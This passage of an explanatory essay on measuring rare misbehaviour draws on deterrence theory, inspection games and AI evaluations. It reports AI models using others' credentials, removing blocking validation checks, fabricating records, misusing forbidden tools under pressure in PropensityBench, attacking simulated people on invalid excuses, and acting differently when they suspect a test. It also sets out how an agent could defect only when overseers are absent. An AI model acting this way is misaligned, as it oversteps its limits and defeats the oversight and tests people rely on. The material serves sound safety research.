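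*The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (Estes, 1956) showed that averaging preserves the form of some curves and changes the form of others, so the shape of individual curves cannot be inferred from the group curve alone. Estes still thought group curves were useful for testing a specific theory about individuals, because such a theory implies a particular group curve, which the data can contradict. For instance, the company's chart rules out the theory that all five sites share one sharp threshold, since the pooled rate would then have jumped from 0 to 100%.

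In *The Learning Curve*, Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam (2004) examined the individual records of pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard learning experiments. Individual animals typically went from untrained to well-trained performance abruptly, often in nearly a single step. The gradual rise in the group learning curve was an artifact of averaging. The researchers concluded that the group curve cannot be used to estimate how fast animals learn, and recommended measuring when each animal begins to respond.

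The animal studies show that even a very smooth average from well-controlled experiments is weak evidence that individuals change gradually. They are not evidence that employees or AI models have sharp thresholds, because learning over time is a different process from responding to a payoff.

Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times so that they can distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They measure consistency by averaging (2s − 1)² over the tasks, where s is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that fails at random 10% of the time on every task has an s of 0.9 throughout and a consistency of 0.64. An agent that always fails on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest has the same overall failure rate but a consistency of 1. An agent also fails every time at a task that is too hard for it, so the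 tester would still have to vary the payoff to find out whether it caused the failures.

Lining up agents' records at each agent's first defection creates an artificial jump in the defection rate. The rate before that point is zero by definition, so even agents that defect at random will seem to switch suddenly.

### What random sampling can establish

Random samples of real work avoid some of these problems. If auditors draw 30,000 jobs at random from actual use, examine each one properly and find no defections, the average defection rate in that work is below about 1 in 10,000. This holds whether the agent responds in a step, along a logit curve or in some other way, because the rule of three requires only that the jobs be drawn at random.

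The sample also bounds the average harm, provided there is a limit on how much one job can lose. If the largest possible loss is 1,000,000, defections cost at most 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 per job on average. This bound is weak, but the overseer can tighten it without more testing. If the company bars the agent from handling payments over 10,000, and no job can then lose more than that, the bound falls to 1 per job.

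If the records show the size of each payment, auditors can also deliberately sample unevenly by examining all the large ones. Finding no defections in 300 large payments puts the defection rate in that group below about 1%. If one job in 10,000 has a large payment, a random sample would need about 3 million jobs to include 300 of them.

All of this evidence is about past work. Auditors who randomly sample real jobs find a defection only after the damage is done, and the bound no longer applies if next year's jobs offer larger gains.

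Searching for failures is an alternative to sampling. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. In the audits, agents with a large computing budget look for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were blocking progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. A search can prove that a failure is possible, but it cannot measure how often it happens in use. The agents can find failures that would never occur in practice, and they miss others if they look in the wrong place.

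### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They aim to use a test of 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that each test query produces the bad behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. This gives more information than a single response, which either contains the behaviour or does not. A request that the model refused may have had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extend the line to rarer queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the study of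 the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant ratio each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01, so −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of 0.1, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of 0.32. A developer who saw no failures in the test would have good reason to expect some after release.

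Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of 10 of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

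In a second set of experiments, a model answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts that gave it various jobs and personalities. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and the bell curve's by 0.12. Both methods were also used to forecast how common the bad prompts would be, from test sets that contained none. The line was typically wrong by a factor of about 11, and the bell curve by a factor of over 10,000. The line's results are good for predicting something absent from the test, although Jones and colleagues note that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

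The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the worst test cases already lie on the line that the rarer cases will follow. Threshold switching breaks the second assumption. An exact maximiser has a defection probability of 0 on every job below its threshold, so there is nothing to fit. If it also lapses at a rate of 0.002, all the test jobs have that probability, and the extended line stays at 0.002 however many jobs the tester asks about, even though the actual probability on a job above the threshold is 1.

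Agents with finite payoff sensitivity fall in between. Suppose the share of jobs that offer a gain of more than x is e⁻ˣ, so that one job in 1,000 offers at least 6.9 and one in 100,000 offers at least 11.5. The next table shows the results of a simplified version of the method for logit agents with a threshold of 10, using the most tempting job in 100 and in 1,000 to forecast the most tempting in 100,000.

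| Payoff sensitivity | Defection probability, top job in 1,000 | Forecast, top job in 100,000 | Actual, top job in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0001 | 0.999999 |

The forecast is reasonable for the agent that responds gradually but useless for the one that responds sharply. Below the threshold, −ln p for a sharp agent falls by roughly the same amount for each extra unit of gain and soon gets close to zero, whereas the fitted line assumes that each drop is smaller than the last. The tester would also need to measure a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹³, which nobody could estimate by watching an agent do jobs. Jones and colleagues can compute such numbers for a specific piece of text because a language model assigns a probability to every word.

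The table also assumes that gains rise smoothly from one job to the next. In the mixture with 9,999 gains of 2 and one of 1,000, the ten highest test scores would probably all come from jobs offering 2, so they would give no information about the jump to 1,000. The prompts in the experiments by Jones and colleagues differed in wording, subject and personality, but did not systematically vary what the model stood to gain. The experiments' success is therefore evidence that responses to wording have predictable tails, but it does not show whether responses to payoffs do.

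### Suspecting a test

Conditions other than the payoff may also differ between a test and real use. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on its recent tests of unreleased models. According to 凤凰网, in 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose the agent in the skipped-check example thinks that the job is a test with probability s, that testers catch every skipped check, and that the penalty is 90 either way. It then puts its overall chance of getting caught at s + 0.1(1 − s).

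| Probability the agent gives to a test | Its estimate of the detection rate | Threshold for G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 910 |

A tester might stage 3,000 jobs with a gain of 100. An agent that sees a 0.5 probability of being tested on these jobs will run every check, but the same agent will skip every check in real use if it puts that probability at 0.05. The tester would record the right payoff and no skipped checks. The rule of three would not apply to real use, because the staged jobs differed from real ones in how likely the agent thought it was being tested.

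The 96% is a share of runs, so it should not go into this table as a value of s. A model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it. It may also suspect a test without writing that down, so the other 4% of runs may not be free of suspicion. Even if they were, they are only 120 of the 3,000 runs, and finding no defections in them would put the bound at 2.5%.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, that compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seems to have depended on what the model thought the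 test was for. When it guessed correctly, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, so that the warning looked like something to ignore, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases match only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. The effect may be unknown for the newest models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, a review of the model's internal states linked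 awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema found little in Anthropic's report about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. A single multiplier for suspicion would be hard to defend, since even the direction of the effect varies.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against discounting a model's bad behaviour on the grounds that it believes nothing is real. They recreated the AISI test in which the model had attacked real people. In the simulated versions, Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for thinking its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An analyst who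 sorts runs by whether the model said it was in a simulation may therefore be sorting them by whether it made an excuse, rather than by what it believed.

### Reporting results by payoff

A tester can preserve more of this information by reporting results separately for each payoff range. In the invented results below, the tester deliberately ran more high-payoff jobs than a random sample would contain.

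| Gain offered | Share of real jobs | Tests | Missed checks | Failure rate | Loss per missed check | Expected loss per real job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 | 99% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 5 to 50 | 0.99% | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Over 50 | 0.01% | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The last column multiplies the failure rate by the loss and by the share of real jobs. If the tester published only one number, it might be the pooled test result of 96 failures in 3,330 jobs, or 2.9%, which overstates how often the agent fails in ordinary work and understates how often it fails in the worst band. Weighting each band by its share of real jobs gives 0.4%, the correct average for real use, but this still hides that the agent fails every time in the top band. The tester should report the worst band's failure rate and the loss-weighted total alongside the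 average.

The table also shows where more testing would be most useful. If nobody had tested the top band, its failure rate could be as high as 1, and its expected loss as high as 100 per real job. Thirty tests there without a failure would lower the limit on expected loss to about 9.5, and 300 would lower it to about 1. Another 3,000 jobs with small gains would not lower it at all. PropensityBench, a benchmark that puts AI models under increasing pressure to break rules, also measures behaviour at several levels of a condition.

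The middle band, from 5 to 50, contains the threshold, so its failure rate of 0.20 could mean either that the agent skips a fifth of the checks at every gain in the band or that it skips all of them above 10 and none below. Narrower bands would distinguish these cases, but each would contain fewer tests, and the worst of many small bands can look bad by chance. If the true failure rate is 2% everywhere and the tester runs 100 jobs in each of 20 bands, there is about a 65% chance that at least one band shows a rate of 5% or more. The tester should rerun the worst band before drawing conclusions from it.

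The loss-weighted total depends heavily on the estimate of the largest loss, which is often a guess. If the loss in the top band were 10 million instead of 1 million, the total would be almost ten times as high, even if the agent behaved the same way. The bands should also be based on the gain as the agent sees it, but a tester may not know what the agent values or how likely it thinks it is to get caught. Finally, the shares in the table are based on the assumption that high-payoff jobs arrive at random, which is wrong for an agent that can choose when to defect.

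## When the agent and its overseer respond to each other

An agent that can choose when to defect will wait until its chances are good. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day, and who attacks only when that chance is at least some minimum. Suppose the chance on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker who picks days at random succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance of at least 0.5 succeeds 75% of the time, and one who waits for at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time but attacks on only one day in ten.

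The defences are the same in all three cases. A security team that staged attacks on random days would measure a success rate of 50%, which badly understates what a patient attacker can do. Similarly, an agent that knows which days the overseer is away can skip the check only on those days and never get caught, even if the average detection rate is 0.1.

The example is aimed at probabilistic risk assessment, the wider method that uses estimates like SPAR-H's. In its counterterrorism version, risk is the probability of an attempted attack, times the probability that the attempt succeeds, times the loss if it does. The probability of success has no single value until the analyst specifies how patient the attacker is.

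### Forecasts that attackers can use

An attacker may also react to the forecast. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the list. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. That leaves the third, which the attacker carries out. The two attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero, and any other ranking would fail in the same way.

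A forecast can also cause the attack it predicts. If the attacker is unsure what will work and copies the defender's top-ranked option, the forecast comes true no matter how the analysts chose that option. Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would then be as accurate as the experts. A pump's failure rate, by contrast, doesn't depend on the ranking the analysts publish.

Secrecy would prevent both problems, but the attacker might still learn something that the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one attack. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and both sides know this. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. Since B is more likely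 to succeed, a conventional analysis predicts with certainty that the attacker will choose it and recommends heavy protection for B's target.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected number of lives saved is

Protect B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

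Protect both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The next table gives the expected deaths under each defence. In the last row, the attacker picks A if both plans would work and gives up if neither would.

| What the attacker can research | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Deaths, B protected heavily | Deaths, both protected lightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither plan | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
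| B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender knows the same facts about the targets in every row, but the chance of attack B ranges from 0.42 to 1. Brown and Cox suggest that better information can make attackers less dangerous, because they abandon plans that would fail. In this example, an attacker who can research both plans gives up 28% of the time, while one who can research only B always attacks. Even so, the chance of a successful attack is 72% with either kind of research, compared with 60% without any.

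Past attacks can mislead the defender too, if the attackers differ in skill. These are invented figures from the same paper:

| | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A. If that pushes both groups towards B, their success rates will roughly double, because each does about twice as well with B. This assumes that elite attackers would do as well in a thousand B attacks as they did in eleven. They presumably chose A a thousand times for a reason, such as cost, that might also keep them from switching.

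### Whether to put a probability on an attack

The dispute began with the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain event and gives each branch a probability. In its 2008 review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Research Council objected that the tree treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage the attack would do.

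The reviewers wanted the department to add models in which the attacker chooses whatever best serves its goals. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage. The reviewers called this model very conservative and accepted that any one of their alternatives may not be enough on its own.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended attack probabilities against this criticism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which an analyst can hold about a terrorist's plans as well as about an earthquake. The analyst estimates the chance of an attack from the current defences and intelligence, then estimates it again when the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and ordinary risk analysis. But they accept that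 it is very hard to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision-makers the old and new estimates together.

They also make the practical argument that analysts who avoid numbers use words instead. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, of the board that produced it, had odds of 65 to 35 in mind, but the State Department took the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the others who had worked on the estimate what odds they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

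Brown and Cox's paper attacked this defence. Ezell and a co-author answered that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have.

Both sides accept that terrorists adapt, and Brown and Cox do not object to expert probabilities as such. A defender who knows that the attacker can research only B can assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to the two attacks and get the right answer with ordinary arithmetic. The two sides disagree about what a defender should do without knowing which row of the table applies. Ezell and colleagues think the defender can put a probability on each row. Brown and Cox would instead choose the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which is light protection for both targets, with a worst-case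 loss of 144,000 compared with 342,000.

Minimizing expected deaths often leads to the same choice as the worst-case rule. If the defender thinks the three rows equally likely, heavy protection for B leaves 194,000 expected deaths and light protection for both leaves 136,000, so light protection is the better choice by either method. But if the defender is 90% sure that the attacker can't research either plan, and splits the other 10% evenly between the other two rows, heavy protection for B leaves about 80,000 expected deaths and light protection for both leaves 122,000. Heavy protection for B is then better by expected deaths, while light protection for both is still better by the worst-case rule.

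The main question is how far to trust the defender's beliefs about what the attacker will know. Brown and Cox put little trust in them, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' political forecasts were slightly less useful than random guesses. That is a good reason to distrust a figure like 90% unless the defender has a record to check it against. It is a weaker reason to ignore beliefs altogether, because the worst-case rule also depends on someone's judgment of which cases are possible.

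### Working out the attacker's choice

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua model a defender who assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility but is unsure what the attacker values and believes. The defender assigns probability distributions to those values and beliefs, then works out the attacker's best choice for each combination. The probability of a given attack is the total probability of the combinations in which that attack is the best choice.

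For the skipped check, suppose the penalty is 90 and the overseer thinks the agent's estimate of the detection rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. An agent with G = 12 skips the check if its estimate is below 12/102, or about 0.118. The overseer should put the probability of defection at 0.118/0.2, or 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.26 at G = 5 and 0.91 at G = 20. The probability rises gradually with G because the overseer is unsure where the threshold lies, even though the agent would switch all at once.

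This approach still uses degrees of belief but derives them from a model of the attacker's decision. Rios and Rios Insua object to making attack probabilities proportional to expected utility, as Paté-Cornell and Guikema do, because an attacker who maximises it would always choose the best option. They also reject game theory's usual assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, which is hard to defend when terrorists try to conceal theirs.

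The attacker's best choice may depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do. In one of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, the defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and hijackers must act without knowing the decision. The defender has to estimate what the hijackers believe about the marshals, which depends on what the hijackers think the defender believes about them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add. They can then use a deliberately vague distribution for the last level and check how much it affects the answer.

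### The inspection game

Game theory avoids this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each the best response to the other. Neither side then has a reason to change, even if both know what is predicted. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, applies the idea to speeding. The police patrol more when more people speed, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out. Tsebelis calls treating an opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and thinks Becker commits it in his account of crime.

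Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, use a simple version of this inspection game. A violator gains 5 by breaking a rule and pays a penalty of 25 if an inspector checks. Unlike the agent in the skipped check, the violator keeps the 5 even if inspected. An inspection costs the inspector 5 and earns a reward of 10 if it finds a violation.

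If inspectors never check, everyone violates. Checking then pays, so inspectors always check, and everyone complies. Checking is now a waste of money, so the inspectors stop, and the cycle starts again. No fixed pair of actions can last, so both sides must randomise. Let c be the inspection rate and v the violation rate. The expected gains are

Violating: 5 − 25c

Inspecting: 10v − 5

Both are zero when c = 0.2 and v = 0.5. Each side is then at its threshold and gains nothing by changing. An observer would see a steady violation rate of 50%, although both sides maximise exactly.

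The inspector's payoffs determine the violation rate, and the violator's payoffs determine the inspection rate. The violation rate rises gradually with the cost of an inspection, and would be 10% if an inspection cost 1 instead of 5. If the penalty were 6 instead of 25, inspectors would check 83% of the time instead of 20%, but half the people would still commit violations. Tsebelis proves that in equilibrium, larger penalties and larger rewards for compliance both reduce enforcement and leave crime unchanged.

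A logit curve fitted to an agent's defections in this game can give the wrong expected gain from violating. If the violation rate is 10%, the curve implies that violators expect to lose, but their expected gain is exactly zero.

The standard solution assumes that police officers and drivers consciously randomise, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes. This may seem implausible, but Tsebelis argues that they don't need to. Similar rates arise if each person does what is best for them and people's payoffs differ slightly in ways that their opponents can't observe. He also argues that short-sighted people who choose whatever gave them a higher payoff last time will reach the same equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker found partial support for this in a simulation. Agents who learned from experience and made no random errors matched the predicted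 rates on average, but their actual rates fluctuated widely.

Other critics objected to the game itself. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argues that the players should meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook argues that two players are not enough. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading, particularly for tax evasion, because the players' payoffs are not independent.

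The result also requires that inspectors can stop inspecting when it no longer benefits them. Suppose a law forces them to check 25% of the time whatever they find. Violating then has an expected payoff of 5 − 6.25 = −1.25, so an exact maximiser never violates. The penalty matters again under such a law, because if it were doubled to 50, any inspection rate above 10% would be enough to deter violations.

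Rauhut and Junker tested the game on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could steal from one another's accounts, and others could pay to inspect them. The penalty was 6 in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the rest. According to the theory, raising the penalty should leave thefts at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. In the experiment that began with the low penalty, raising it cut thefts from about 60% to about 40% and inspections from about 52% to about 36%. A second experiment, with the order reversed, had similar results.

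The inspectors therefore reacted much less than the theory predicts, and the higher penalty did deter theft. Simulated agents whose decisions were about half random behaved much like the participants. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists.

### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues treat AI training as a similar game. Their solver is the model described earlier, which gains Ω by misbehaving and loses D if an audit catches it. The auditor is a second model with rewards of its own. Suppose it earns 4 for catching a bad answer, every audit costs it 1, and auditing a good answer costs it another 1 as a false alarm. If the solver answers properly with probability q, an audit is worth

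4(1 − q) − q − 1 = 3 − 5q

This is zero at q = 0.6. In general, the equilibrium q is the catch reward minus the audit cost, divided by the catch reward plus the false-alarm cost, which here is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1). The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate, which is Ω/D.

| Case | Audit rate | Proper answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ω = 6, D = 50 | 12% | 60% |
| Penalty D doubled to 100 | 6% | 60% |
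| Benefit Ω doubled to 12 | 24% | 60% |
| Catch reward raised from 4 to 9 | 12% | 80% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.5 | 12% | 70% |

Doubling the penalty makes the outcome slightly worse for the humans in charge. The solver still misbehaves 40% of the time, but the auditor checks less often, so the share of all answers that are bad and unaudited rises from 35.2% to 37.6%.

Noise can make auditing worthwhile even when the solver always tries to behave. This happens if solvers make honest errors, the judge who settles each audit sometimes condemns good answers, and the catch reward is large enough. The auditor then audits everything, which Agarwal and colleagues still consider undesirable where audits are expensive.

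They also caution that the mixed equilibrium is generally not stable, so training may not settle there. If the solver answers properly more than 60% of the time, auditing is not worthwhile and the auditor learns to do less of it. Once the audit rate drops below 12%, the solver learns to misbehave more, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The two rates can keep cycling, and a tester who measured the solver while audits were frequent would see its behaviour improving and might expect that to continue.

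Their remedy is a controller that keeps changing the rewards to try to hold the pair near a state where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to check. That state is not an equilibrium under any fixed rewards of this kind. In their experiment, the solver and auditor both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then either abstained or wrote a test meant to make the program fail. In each of 80 rounds, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well but still trying the uncertain ones.

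With the controller, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%. They ended at 59.8% and 60.8% with two kinds of fixed rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver trained without an auditor. The controller's final figure was 52% lower than the best of these. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the controller's solver wrote 32% fewer wrong programs than one with fixed rewards, but it abstained far more often and solved fewer problems overall.

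This is promising for the controller, though each method had only one training run. It is weak evidence about strategic misbehaviour, because a wrong program can be an honest mistake and a solver can avoid mistakes by abstaining. The experiment also did not test whether fixed rewards produce the equilibrium rates in the formula.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to keep oversight from weakening. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest, and the auditor can't lower that share. With an accurate judge, Ω = 6 and D = 50, randomly reviewing 13% of the unflagged answers makes misbehaviour unprofitable whatever the auditor does. If D is 100, 7% is enough. As with the law that fixes the inspection rate, the penalty deters again because the overseer can't relax when the agent behaves well.

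### Putting the overseer into the incentive factor

An incentive factor that contains only the agent's payoffs treats the detection rate as fixed, which may be reasonable just after a payoff changes. If D doubles while the audit rate is still 12%, the solver loses 12 on average by misbehaving and gains only 6, so an exact maximiser stops. The effect fades when the auditor finds little to catch and audits less. Tsebelis expects the same pattern with traffic fines, so a short trial of a larger penalty could greatly overstate its lasting effect.

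The factor therefore needs the overseer's payoffs, and also the overseer's sensitivity to them. Suppose both models use logit choice. With a solver sensitivity of 1 and an auditor sensitivity of μ, the two rates must satisfy

odds of a proper answer = exp(aD − 6)

odds of an audit = exp(μ(3 − 5q))

Here a is the audit rate. Solving the two equations together gives a quantal response equilibrium of the kind that McKelvey and Palfrey defined.

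| Auditor's sensitivity, μ | Misbehaviour at D = 50 | Misbehaviour at D = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.1% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 36% | 35% |
| Infinite | 40% | 40% |

The less sensitive auditor, much like the inspectors in Leipzig, keeps checking even when it loses by doing so, which makes the penalty effective. The more sensitive auditor checks less as soon as the solver behaves better. If an analyst measured the effect of doubling the penalty under the first auditor and applied it as a multiplier under the second, they would predict that misbehaviour would fall by a factor of about 34, when it would fall by only about 4%.

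## How people and AI models respond as payoffs change

An experiment can tell a step from a steep curve only if it offers gains close to the threshold. Under logit choice, raising the probability of defection from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which takes an increase in expected gain of about 4.4 divided by the payoff sensitivity. In the skipped check, an agent with a sensitivity of 1 goes from 10% to 90% between G = 7.6 and G = 12.4, and an agent with a sensitivity of 10 does so between 9.76 and 10.24. A tester who offered only gains of 5 and 20 would see both agents almost never defect at 5 and almost always defect at 20, which is nearly what an exact maximiser would do.

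The tester also has to repeat the same job at each gain. In 30 repeats at G = 9, an exact maximiser runs every check, while an agent with a sensitivity of 1 skips about nine. The repeats must be independent, so that the agent doesn't react to earlier ones, and only the payoff may change. Most experiments on people and AI models fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

### Arrest and lying

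Criminologists usually assume that each extra percentage point of arrest risk deters crime equally. Loughran, Pogarsky and colleagues (2012), in *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory*, tested this with interviews from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. Participants rated how likely they were to get caught for various crimes and reported which crimes they had committed.

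A higher perceived risk of arrest made no difference to offending until it reached about 0.3 to 0.4. Above that range it deterred offending, and the effect was much stronger among people who thought arrest very likely. A police campaign that raised the perceived risk from 0.1 to 0.2 might therefore have no effect, and its evaluators could wrongly conclude that these offenders ignore risk.

Deterrence starts at this threshold, but some people still offend above it. A risk-neutral offender who loses the gain when caught stops at a risk of 0.35 if the gain is about 54% of the penalty. If all the participants had been in that position, offending would have ended above 0.35. Instead, it declined over a wide range, which could mean that people had different sharp thresholds or that each responded gradually. The interviews can't distinguish these explanations because they mostly compare different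 people, who may also differ in experience or temperament. The flat part of the curve does suggest that few participants had a threshold below 0.3.

In *Incentives and Cheating* (2017), Kajackaite and Gneezy varied the reward for lying in the laboratory. In one game, participants rolled a die in private and won money if they reported a particular number. In the other, called the mind game, participants thought of a number before rolling and won if they said the roll matched it. Someone who secretly watched the die could expose a liar in the first game but not in the second.

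Larger rewards led to more lying in the mind game but not in the ordinary die game. Kajackaite and Gneezy conclude that fear of exposure discourages people from lying, in addition to any dislike of lying itself. This matters for the incentive factor because the same increase in reward had different effects depending on whether anyone could find out about the lie.

The experimenters can't identify individual liars in either game. They can only compare the share of reported wins with the one in six that honest players would report. For example, if half the participants claim a win, about 40% of those who lost must have lied. As with the interviews, the experimenters can't tell from a rise in that share whether individual people switch sharply.

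### Twelve levels of pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest AI experiment with graded conditions. It gave language models tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, such as copying oneself or acquiring resources. Each task came with two simulated tools that could complete it. One was safe, and the instructions forbade the other and described the harm it would do. The experiment combined each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

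The safe tool always failed. It returned an error message that attributed the failure to the system behind the tool, so that the model wouldn't look for a mistake of its own. The model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it gave up or used all of its 12 turns, it received a message that increased the pressure, and then had up to 12 more turns. There were 12 such messages, from increasingly senior people, and the model could see the whole history throughout. The run ended as soon as the model used the forbidden tool.

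The pressure could come from deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model, offers of power or a lack of oversight. In the deadline version, the time left fell from over six months to under an hour, and in the oversight version, the chance of detection fell from over 90% to 0.01%.

On average, the 12 models misused the tool in 18.6% of tasks without any pressure messages and in 46.9% by the highest level of pressure. The next table shows each model's results and how much its odds of misuse grew. The last column covers runs in which the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name.

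| Model | No pressure | By highest level | Odds multiplied by | By highest level, harmless name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 5.2 | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 2.2 | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 5.8 | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 2.7 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 17 | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 9.2 | 61.9% |
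| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 3.3 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 3.7 | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 2.2 | 80.0% |
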